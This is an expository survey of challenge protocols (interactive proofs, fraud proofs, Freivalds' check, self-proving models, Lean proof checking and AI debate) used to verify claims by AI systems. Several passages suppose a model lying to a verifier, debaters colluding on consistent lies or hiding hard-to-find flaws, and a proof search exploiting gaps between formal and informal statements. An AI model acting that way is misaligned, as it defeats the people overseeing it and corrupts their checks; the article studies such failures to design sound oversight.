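# AI models and automated checkers as challengers in interactive proof and debate protocols

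## Provers, challengers and arbiters

A challenge protocol is a procedure for deciding whether to accept a claim that is too long or too difficult for the person relying on it to check in full. It has three roles. The prover makes a claim and defends it. The challenger looks for a flaw and, on finding one, forces the prover to defend that point. The arbiter settles any small point still in dispute at the end.

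Only the arbiter must be trusted. It can do very little work, and may be a short program or a person with a few minutes to spare. The prover may have far more computing power than the arbiter, and it may lie. The challenger needs enough computing power to find the flaw in a false claim, often about as much as the prover has.

These protocols are older than modern AI, but AI has given them a new use. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model that writes long legal contracts. To produce a single training label, a person would have to read a whole contract and judge every passage. If another program or model could read the contract and raise objections, people would need to judge only the objections. Whether a machine can challenge well enough for this depends a good deal on the protocol's rules and on what the challenger stands to gain.

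### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose a prover runs a program for 1,000,000 steps and reports the result, but a challenger runs the same program and gets a different result. The arbiter can run only a step or so. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the usual solution, a binary search.

Both parties agree on the state of the machine at the start and disagree on its state after step 1,000,000. The arbiter asks each of them for the state after step 500,000. If their answers match, the parties diverge in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The parties still agree at the start of that half and disagree at its end, so the arbiter can repeat the question at its midpoint. If the prover went wrong at step 700,000, the answers match at 500,000, differ at 750,000, and match at 625,000 and 687,500. After ten rounds, fewer than 1,000 steps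 are left. After twenty, only one is left, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The arbiter runs that step from the state both parties accept and sees whose result is right.

The prover gains nothing by also lying about the intermediate states to steer the search elsewhere. An honest challenger agrees only to correct states, so the search always ends at a step that starts from a correct state and for which the prover has given a wrong result. By the same argument, a challenger who disputes a correct result loses to an honest prover. If both parties lie, the procedure guarantees nothing. A party can also stop responding. According to *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018), an incorrect result cannot withstand such a challenge "apart from timeouts", so the rules have to include deadlines.

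A machine's state may run to gigabytes, which is too much to send to the arbiter twenty times, so the parties send hashes instead. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same string. In Nehab and Teixeira's account, each party builds a Merkle tree by hashing every word of the memory, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating this until a single hash represents the whole state. For the last step, the arbiter needs only the few words that the step reads or writes, each with the neighbouring hashes along its path to the top of the tree. With 2³⁰ words of memory, that is 30 hashes per word.

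For a computation of t steps with s words of memory and hashes of length k, the arbiter does on the order of k log t + k log s work, and each party to a dispute does on the order of t + ks log t. Doubling the length of the computation roughly doubles the work of running it and adds one round for the arbiter. The machine has to be deterministic, because if two honest runs could give different states, a mismatch would not show that somebody had lied.

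### Completeness, soundness and oracles

A protocol is complete if a prover with a correct claim can get it accepted, and sound if the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) attaches an error rate to each property. The verifier must accept a correct claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c when the prover follows the protocol, and reject a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s against every possible prover. The two error rates must add up to less than 1, which rules out a verifier that accepts every claim with the same probability p. Such a verifier has ε_c = 1 − p and ε_s = p, which add up to exactly 1.

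When the challenger is a separate party, soundness depends on it. In the example above, the arbiter never looks at the other 999,999 steps, so a false result stands if nobody disputes it. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) states that a client who gives a computation to several servers gets the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. No honest majority is needed, but the honest server has to do the whole computation every time.

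Nobody knows how to write a program for some steps, such as judging whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists treat such a step as a query to an oracle, a source that gives answers but can't be inspected. Chen and colleagues name human judgment and the web as examples of oracles. When the oracle is a person, the number of queries measures how much human time the protocol uses.

Two competing provers can eliminate nearly all of the verifier's oracle queries. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), the verifier asks both provers each question and continues as long as their answers match. At the first mismatch, it asks the oracle that question, learns which prover lied, and relies on the other from then on. One oracle query is enough, however many questions the verifier has. The result assumes that one of the provers always answers truthfully and that the oracle is deterministic, which human judges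 are not reliably. A single prover does not allow this reduction in general. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Intuitively, if the outcome depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

### Where the protocols come from

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced interactive proofs, contrasting proofs that can be written down in a book with proofs that can be explained in class, where listeners ask questions. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier, which acts as both challenger and arbiter, can toss coins and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. In one example, the prover claims that a number x is not a square modulo m, which means that no square leaves the same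 remainder as x when divided by m. The verifier squares a random number and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the square, on tails the square multiplied by x, and the prover has to say how the coin fell. If the claim is true, heads gives a square modulo m and tails a non-square, and a powerful prover can tell them apart. If the claim is false, both cases give random squares and the prover can only guess, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. The verifier could not have settled the claim by itself, but it can check the prover's answers because it knows how each coin fell. Shamir later proved that interactive proofs cover exactly PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

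Soon afterwards, Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz added a second prover with the opposite interest, according to Kol and Raz (2014) in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. One prover argues that a statement is true, the other argues that it is false, and an efficient verifier questions each in private. The model assumes that whichever prover is right is also honest. With one round of questions, such games can decide every problem in PSPACE, and with polynomially many rounds they can decide every problem solvable in exponential time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, applied the idea to AI by having two models argue before a human judge, with a payoff for the winner. A person who cannot tell whether an answer is right may be able to tell once somebody has pointed out a flaw. The alleged flaw may itself be wrong, so the other side gets to reply.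 For a long simulation, Irving and colleagues propose the same halving as above, with one debater stating intermediate results and the other naming the half that contains the lie. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as an empirical matter. Chen and colleagues find this assumption worrying, and add that the two models would need equal abilities.

Protocols in which challengers put money at risk developed around blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Computation on such a ledger is expensive because every computer repeats it. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, designed a system called TrueBit for the Ethereum blockchain. A "Solver" posts a result, anyone may check it and become a "Challenger", and the network acts as the "Judges" who run the disputed step. Participants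 put down deposits, and both wrong answers and bogus challenges carry penalties. Teutsch and Reitwießner do not assume that one honest and diligent checker exists. They write that someone who gives computing time out of loyalty "most likely does not exist" in a large public system, and they assume instead that everybody maximises profit.

The largest use of the idea so far is in optimistic rollups, services that execute transactions away from the ledger and post the results to it. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how results count as correct unless somebody objects within a set period, typically a week. Both sides place stakes, then narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving the computation until they reach a single instruction. Arbitrum, one such rollup, began using a new dispute protocol called BoLD on Ethereum on 12 February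 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party might have to post about 60 transactions to complete a BoLD dispute, and that an attacker who got a false claim confirmed could take assets worth around $10 billion. Others have proposed stakes and bounties for mathematics, including in the SPRIG protocol of *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021).

### Equilibrium

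An honest party is assumed to follow the rules, but a profit-seeking party follows them only when no other option is more profitable. If a client hires two agents to run the same computation, for example, they could avoid the work by agreeing on a wrong answer. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) counters this with a large reward for an agent who breaks the agreement and tells the truth. Guarantees about profit-seeking parties take the form of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own.

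- In a Nash equilibrium no party can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends only noise are in Nash equilibrium.
- In a Stackelberg equilibrium one party, the leader, commits itself first, and chooses in the knowledge that the follower will make its best reply. For example, a tax office announces what share of returns it will audit, and taxpayers then decide how honestly to file.
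- In a dominant-strategy equilibrium each party has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them.
- A perfect Bayesian equilibrium applies where parties move in turn and some have information that others lack. Each party acts as well as it can at every point given its beliefs, and revises those beliefs by the rules of probability from what it sees the others do. For example, only sellers of sound cars can afford to offer a warranty, so buyers who see a warranty conclude that the car is sound.

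A party with a dominant strategy need not guess what anyone else will do. A Nash equilibrium means only that no party can do better by changing its own strategy alone, and the outcome may still be worthless. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a verifier that ignores its prover, where neither side can establish a useful protocol alone.

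### What fills the challenger's place

Most of the theorems do not specify what the challenger is. It may be a fixed program. For example, a rollup validator can run software that re-executes the transactions and compares the outcome, which catches any discrepancy in the result but no other kind of fault. The challenger may also be a trained model, such as a debater in Irving and colleagues' proposal, which can handle ordinary prose and informal mathematics, though nobody can list in advance which errors it will find. It may be a paid agent, meaning a person or firm that challenges for a reward and can use any tools. Or it may be a person helped by a model that marks suspicious passages, with the person deciding which to dispute.

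These categories overlap in practice, since a paid agent will often run a program or a model. The distinction still matters because their failures need different remedies. A bigger bounty won't fix a bug in a program, and a better model won't help if the operator has decided not to run it.

When the challenger is a model, its payoff in training is a reward (or, with the sign reversed, a loss), which is a number that the training algorithm computes from the model's output and uses to adjust the model so that outputs that score well become more likely. Anil and colleagues set the verifier's loss to the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to the answer the prover is defending. A prover that raises this probability from 10% to 90% cuts its loss from about 2.3 to about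 0.1, whether or not the answer is true. Training could settle at an equilibrium of such a game but is not guaranteed to, and Irving and colleagues list reaching one among their hopes.

A deployed model usually gets no further training, and the payoff is money for its operator. A $1,000 bounty doesn't change the model, but it affects whether the operator will spend $50 on computing time to run the model on a given claim, and what the operator does with the model's objections. A model might respond to a mention of the bounty in its instructions, but it would do so because of its training, not because of the payment. The money could also become a training reward if operators trained their models on the winnings. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* suggests that software agents could learn this way by playing in its market for proofs.

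### How a challenger fails

A challenger may miss the error in a false claim. This is unlikely when it can rerun a program and compare the results, but it cannot rerun a contract or an informal proof, and it may lack the skill to find the flaw in one.

A challenger may also stop checking. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) observes that even when verification takes little effort, assuming that somebody else has done it takes less, as long as cheating seems unlikely. Teutsch and Reitwießner similarly point out that bounties attract checkers only while they expect to find something. Checkers therefore have less reason to check as provers behave better. If they stop, a false claim can go through unopposed, which harms soundness in the same way as a missed error.

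The challenger may instead dispute a correct claim, which threatens completeness. If the arbiter is a machine that can run the last step, the claim survives, although the false alarm delays the prover and the challenger loses its deposit. A human arbiter who cannot quite follow the disputed point gives less protection, because a plausible objection may be enough to make them reject a true claim.

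## Fixed programs as challengers

The simplest challenger is a program whose every move is specified in advance. Somebody has to run it, but its checking doesn't depend on a bounty or deposit. Nor does it depend on how likely cheating seems, so the program checks just as thoroughly when provers have been honest for years. In the protocols below, the same program usually also gives the verdict, which makes it a verifier in the sense of interactive proofs.

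A fixed program can question a prover with vastly more computing power because the program uses randomness to choose its questions. Even a prover that has read the program's code can't predict those random choices, so it has to defend a false claim against questions it could not prepare for.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose a prover multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and claims that the product is C. Recomputing the product by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test:

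1. Toss n coins and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept if the two columns match, and reject otherwise.

Each of the three products is a matrix times a single column, which takes n² multiplications. For n = 10,000, one round takes 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product.

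A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if D times r is zero in every row, including row i. With all the coins except the j-th fixed, changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the result in row i by exactly that non-zero entry, so at most one of the coin's two values can give zero. The chance of a miss is therefore at most 1/2, however the prover chose the wrong entries.

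Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover reports a matrix C with 51 instead of 50 in the last entry. If the coins give r = (0, 1), the verifier computes (22, 50) from A and B and (22, 51) from C, so it rejects. It also rejects with r = (1, 1), where it gets (41, 93) and (41, 94). With r = (1, 0) or (0, 0), the results match and the verifier accepts C. The verifier therefore catches the error in two of the four outcomes, the lowest detection rate the argument allows.

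Each round uses new coin flips, so the rounds miss errors independently. After 20 rounds, the probability that a wrong product has passed them all is at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For n = 10,000, the 20 rounds take less than 1% of the computation needed for the full multiplication.

The prover must commit to C before r is chosen at random. If it knew in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass.

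### Certificates for an AI solver's determinant

Such a program rejects a wrong result whether the prover lied or made a mistake, which makes it useful for checking AI systems that err without intending to deceive. Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics*, an abstract for the 2026 International Congress on Mathematical Software, uses the example of a determinant, a single number computed from a square matrix, here a large matrix A with whole-number entries. The prover is an AI-based solver that may get some of its steps wrong, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how the solver does its computations.

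The solver first states the determinant Δ. The verifier picks a random prime p only after that, and both sides then calculate modulo p. If Δ is wrong, it differs from the true determinant by a non-zero whole number. Few primes divide that number, so the two determinants will almost certainly have different remainders modulo p.

To prove the remainder, the solver multiplies A by a simple matrix with a known determinant, giving a matrix B. It sends the verifier the characteristic polynomial of B, whose value at zero is the determinant of B up to sign, and the characteristic polynomial of B without its last row and column. The verifier checks that these polynomials have no common factor, picks a random number r₁, and asks the solver for the column w that satisfies (r₁I − B)w = e, where I is the identity matrix and e has a 1 in the last place and zeros elsewhere. The verifier can check w by multiplying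 a matrix by a column once, which is much less work than solving the equations.

By a standard rule of linear algebra, the last entry of w must equal the second polynomial divided by the first, both evaluated at r₁. If the solver sent false polynomials, their ratio matches the true ratio at no more than about 2n values of r₁, and the verifier draws r₁ from a far larger range. The polynomials must have no common factor, because otherwise a solver could alter both and leave their ratio unchanged. Once the polynomials pass this check, the verifier reads off the determinant of B, divides it by the known determinant of the simple matrix, and compares the result with Δ.

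Apart from logarithmic factors, the certificate's length is proportional to n, and checking it takes time proportional to n², about as long as reading the matrix.

The protocol needs live interaction because each random choice must follow the solver's previous message. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction by having the solver compute the "random" values itself, as hashes of everything it has sent so far. The solver can't predict a hash before choosing the message, so it can't fit the message to the hash. Kaltofen notes that repeated use of this method can be insecure, and proposes that a cloud server issue random bits and time-stamp each step. The abstract describes the protocol and the proposal but reports no trial on an actual AI solver.

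### Models trained to convince a fixed program

An ordinary model may give the right answer but be unable to prove it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore train the prover, which they call a self-proving model. It gives an answer and then responds to a verification program's queries about it over a fixed number of rounds. People write the program by hand and prove that it accepts a wrong answer with at most a small probability s. Hammond and Adam-Day contrast this with systems whose verifier is trained.

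The measure of success is verifiability, the probability that the model convinces the program on a question drawn from a given distribution. A model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s, because the program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

One of the two training methods, transcript learning, starts from records of conversations in which a prover convinced the program. The model learns to reproduce the prover's side word by word. If an efficient honest prover exists, running it produces the records. Otherwise, it may be possible to construct them by working backwards. For example, factoring p − 1 for a given large prime p is generally hard, but one can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. A model could learn from these primes and factorizations to produce primes together with their certificates.

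In the other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with a copy of the program, and training reinforces only the interactions that end in acceptance. This requires no records, but the program gives only a yes or no at the end, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Amit and colleagues suggest using transcript learning until the model succeeds at a modest rate, then switching to reinforcement learning. They also prove that transcript learning converges on a self-proving model, but the proof relies on simplifying assumptions that may not hold for real neural networks.

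The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. The multipliers −1 and 3 are enough to prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The program checks that 6 divides both numbers and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so none can be larger than 6. No multipliers make a wrong answer pass both checks, so s is zero.

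A language model with 6.7 million parameters, trained only to answer, was right 99.8% of the time. After transcript learning, the model was right 98.8% of the time but proved its answer only 60.3% of the time. When the transcripts also spelled out intermediate steps of the calculation, it was right 98.6% of the time and proved its answer 96.7% of the time. Since no wrong answer can pass, the difference between the two rates is the share of answers that were correct but that the model failed to prove. With plain transcript learning, 39.7% of all answers were rejected, made up of 38.5% that were correct and 1.2% that were wrong.

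Soundness is therefore a worst-case guarantee, while the trained model's success is guaranteed only on average, a distinction reflected in the title of the peer-reviewed version, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). Soundness is a property of the program and holds for every question and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power that has studied the code. Classical completeness promises that some honest prover always succeeds, but a trained model only approximates that prover. Its success rate is an average over questions like those it was trained on, and it may fall to zero on unfamiliar ones. A user can rely on each accepted answer individually, but a rejection is little evidence that the answer was wrong.

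### Where human judgment enters

Unlike matrix products and common divisors, the quality of a legal contract has no exact definition. Classical interactive proofs fail when a computation has to consult a person about that quality.

This is because those proofs translate a computation into algebra, writing 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas also have values when x is 17 or 40,000, so the verifier can ask the prover about random numbers far outside 0 and 1, where a prover with a false claim will almost certainly contradict itself. The verifier works out the last formula on its own. A person's judgment has no such formula, so a lawyer can say whether a clause is fair but can't answer a question in which random numbers have replaced the words.

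A proof method relativises if it still works no matter which oracle the computation can query. Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs and PSPACE does not relativise, but the corresponding theorem for debate does. Chen and colleagues cite the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

The proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan mentioned earlier rules this out in general for a single prover. Suppose a computation uses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer reverses the result. A verifier that checks 500 answers at random misses the false one half the time, and it has to check 950 to catch it with 95% probability.

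### Spot-checking robust computations

Chen and colleagues get around the impossibility by restricting the computations to those that are ε-robust, meaning that the output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. To pass off a false output of such a computation, a prover must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and random checks easily find some of them. Some debate protocols impose a related condition, low fractional block sensitivity, on the prover's decomposition.

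Suppose a computation rests on 10,000 human judgments and is 5% robust (ε = 0.05). A false output then requires more than 500 false answers, so a randomly chosen judgment has more than a 5% chance of being false. The chance that 59 random checks all miss the false answers is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 270 checks, it is below one in a million. These bounds depend only on ε and the number of checks, so 59 checks would give the same bound for 10 million judgments.

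Chen and colleagues argue that realistic tasks should be robust, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a handful of human answers means little anyway. If a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, such as by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

That remedy works poorly for their own example of the contract in which every passage has to be right. If the contract has 1,000 passages and one is bad, the whole contract is bad, and a prover has to falsify only that one judgment to hide it. If five people judge each passage and the majority decides, the prover has to falsify three answers out of 5,000, which is an even smaller fraction. Majorities protect against random errors, but a prover can choose which answers to falsify. Spot checks suit claims that depend on the overall pattern of many judgments, and offer little protection when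 a single defect is decisive. Chen and colleagues leave open exactly which tasks redundancy can make robust.

### Holding the prover to its answers

Spot checks work only if the prover has fixed all its answers before the verifier picks which 59 to check. Otherwise the prover can make those 59 true and lie about the rest.

The prover can use a Merkle tree to fix its list of questions and answers. It hashes the whole list and sends the top hash. It then uses a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992 to prove that it knows a list with this hash on which the computation gives the claimed output. The verifier picks 2/ε places at random (40 for a computation that is 5% robust), has the prover reveal those entries, and asks the oracle those questions. A list with too many false answers passes this test with probability at most 1/e², about 13.5%, and repeating the procedure lowers this probability.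 A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same hash, so the guarantee covers only provers with realistic limits on computing power.

A guarantee against all provers is harder to get, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. For example, a computation might first query the oracle about which clauses of a contract are ambiguous, then query it about those clauses. The verifier can check with the oracle that a second-round answer is true, but it must also confirm that the prover asked the right question.

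For this, Chen and colleagues use interactive proofs of proximity. The verifier reads only a few places in a long list, and it is sure to reject the list only if it differs in many places from every acceptable list. The prover gives one such proof for each round of questions. But several lists may be close to the true one, and the prover could switch between them from one proof to the next.

To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each round's list at the start, and every later proof must also show that its list has the right checksum. The checksum comes from an error-correcting code. Many lists share any given checksum, but two different lists that are both close to the true one never do. The proofs keep the prover close to the true list, so there is only one list it can use that matches the checksum. The first round's questions depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive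 proof covers them, and the argument then proceeds one round at a time.

The table compares the four resulting protocols, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. ℓ is the number of queries the computation makes, d is the number of rounds in which it makes them, D is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, and n is the input length. The error in the first two rows is at most 2^(−σ).

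| Setting | Provers covered | Checks with the oracle | Messages back and forth | Verifier's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, all questions fixed in advance | all | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, questions depend on earlier answers | all | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, questions depend on earlier answers | polynomial-time | 1/ε | constant | 1/ε + n |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | polynomial-time | 1 | log n | n |

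The first two protocols save more human time than computer time. The number of checks with the oracle doesn't grow with ℓ, but the verifier's computing time does, because of the term εℓD.

The last protocol doesn't need a robust computation. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if any answer is false, a comparison with the oracle at one random point almost always reveals it. That point is almost never a real question, so the oracle must also have values at points that aren't real questions. A standard construction extends a database in this way, but a human judge can't be extended like this.

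### Why not a second prover

Using a second AI model to argue the other side would remove the need for robustness, because debate works for computations with any oracle. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and the right incentives for both. They add that a dishonest debater could defeat an honest one with an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. If the challenger is a fixed program instead, the guarantee doesn't depend on any model's honesty or skill.

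Using a fixed program as the challenger narrows the range of tasks. The verifier must have an exact description of the computation and lack only the time to run it and ask all the questions. Nobody can write such a description for a task that people don't know how to do, and Chen and colleagues list this case among their open problems. They also leave experiments to future work, so it isn't known how many oversight tasks would meet their conditions.

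### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has an exact definition of proof, and a program can apply it without using randomness. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs that a machine can check. Its kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

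The kernel checks whether the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but the file needs other checks too. It can contain the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof. It can also declare new axioms, or use a command that makes Lean rely on the output of compiled code that the kernel doesn't check. Programs can search for all three. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the ten main files of an earlier OpenAI release contained none of them and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

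noze points out that a person has to read the translation to find out whether the Lean statement matches what its author meant. The checker doesn't detect an error here, because the theorem is true and the proof is valid, even though the theorem isn't the one described in the title.

Suppose somebody claims to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Their Lean file states that the equation holds for some natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and the kernel accepts the proof. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the proof is just that 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The trick is easy to spot in a one-line statement, but much harder to spot when the statement uses a dozen definitions, each built on others, and one of them is slightly too weak.

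A model that searches for any proof the kernel will accept may accidentally find a gap between the formal statement and the informal one, so a challenger is still useful after the kernel has finished. The challenger compares the two statements, and a human reader has to settle the disputes.

The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed that AI-generated proofs should not count as proofs until a program has verified them. In a forum thread opened by Buzzard (2025), *Discussion*, she defends deliberately holding AI to a higher standard than people. She argues that a person's proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page. The author can often supply a missing argument, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake.

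The objections in the thread are mostly practical. Timothy Chow recalls that two mathematicians needed several days to prove in Lean a fact that a combinatorics paper would have stated without proof. If admitting they used a language model means months of such work, he expects people to lie about it. Terence Tao suggests formalising only the most intricate part of a paper and treating the lemmas it relies on as axioms. The kernel's guarantee would then cover only that part, and the lemmas would need the usual human checking. Tao also observes that a machine's proof can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain, and partly pass on, when they work out a proof themselves.

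### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, far more than specialists could read quickly. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and they form 372 groups of related results. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel has not endorsed the findings.

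Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI concedes the unformalised results may contain errors, and that a company representative told Retraction Watch the company had published about half of the results without full verification.

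The first errors emerged within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the problems. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI credits its own internal audit. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that researchers identified errors soon after the release.

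The seventeen corrected manuscripts are about 2.4% of the 722, but one day's corrections are a poor basis for estimating the true error rate, because almost no one had read most of the manuscripts by then. The kinds of error are more informative. Formalising an argument would have exposed a wrong sign that broke it, because the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. The kernel would not have detected a wrong citation or a hypothesis that makes the theorem weaker than the one stated in the manuscript's title.

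For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, the challenger has to be a person or another model. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports two attempts at such a challenge, both described by Melissa Lee in The Conversation. A senior colleague of hers opened the manuscript on a problem that had long interested him, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. Lee gave one of the headline results to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose output described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This output doesn't show that the result is wrong. An arbiter could have settled an objection to a particular line of the proof, but a general dismissal leaves the whole manuscript to be checked.

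## Debate, and the flaw that neither model can find

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for claims that no fixed program can check. The two AI models are the prover and the challenger, a human judge is the arbiter, and the rules narrow the models' dispute to a single point.

In the general form of the game, two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which of them said the most useful true thing. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The recursive form gives the exchange a fixed structure:

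1. The prover states a claim and splits it into subclaims that together would establish it.
2. The challenger picks a subclaim that it says is false.
3. The prover splits that subclaim, the challenger picks again, and they continue until the remaining subclaim is small enough for the judge.
4. The judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. If it is, the prover wins, and otherwise the challenger wins.

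The payoffs are zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both are honest, but nobody has a definition of honesty that could be written into the reward. Two models with a shared reward could agree on lies that sound consistent.

One of their examples applies the halving from the million-step dispute to counting primes. Suppose the prover claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, one more than the true number. It must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 up to 512 and 75 above it, so if the prover's figures add up to 173, at least one is wrong. If it says 97 and 76, the challenger picks the upper half, and the prover must divide the 76 between the two halves of that range. After ten halvings, a single number is left, which the prover has counted wrongly. The judge only has to check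 some additions and test whether that number is prime.

### Why honesty wins if the challenger can see the flaw

If the opening claim is false, at least one subclaim must be false, because true subclaims would together prove it. The challenger picks a false subclaim, and the prover must then defend that smaller claim. This repeats at every level, so the last subclaim is also false, and the judge rejects it.

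If the opening claim is true, the prover can split it into true subclaims at every level. The challenger can then only pick a true subclaim, which the judge accepts. A prover that expects this kind of challenger does best to open with a true claim.

Debate can spare the judge almost all of the checking. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the full argument ends in 970,299 small claims, and the judge looks at only one. That claim is informative only because the challenger chose it as the prover's weakest point.

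To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. If a model may make one statement for the algorithm to check, the model and the algorithm can together solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. If a challenger may reply, the prover wins when there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the algorithm still accepts. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play by both sides gives the right answer.

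The theorem sets no limit on either model's computing power. It also assumes a judge who applies the rules without error, which people may not do. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also point out that halving fails for a simulation with random noise, because a prover could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable.

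*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) does specify the payoffs, giving the first player the probability that the verifier accepts and the second player 1 minus that probability.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must look up, either in the debate or in the question itself. They treat the claim as the output of a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The prover writes down the value of every gate, and the challenger names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name, then looks up that gate's value and its two inputs.

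Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in all, or 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

The judge can't do much better. Each lookup has two possible results, so if a judge makes ℓ lookups, choosing each based on the earlier results, there are fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever visit. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, those places must include every bit, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Allowing the judge to toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three lookups.

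The same method works for any debate with an efficient judge. The prover writes out the judge's computation, and the challenger names the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly with a number of lookups proportional to log n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with limited advice for each length of question.

The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum. The upper bound also depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If that size grows as n², a million-bit input needs a trillion gates and 43 lookups. That is still very few, and most of the lookups are for reading the name of a gate, which a person would do at a glance.

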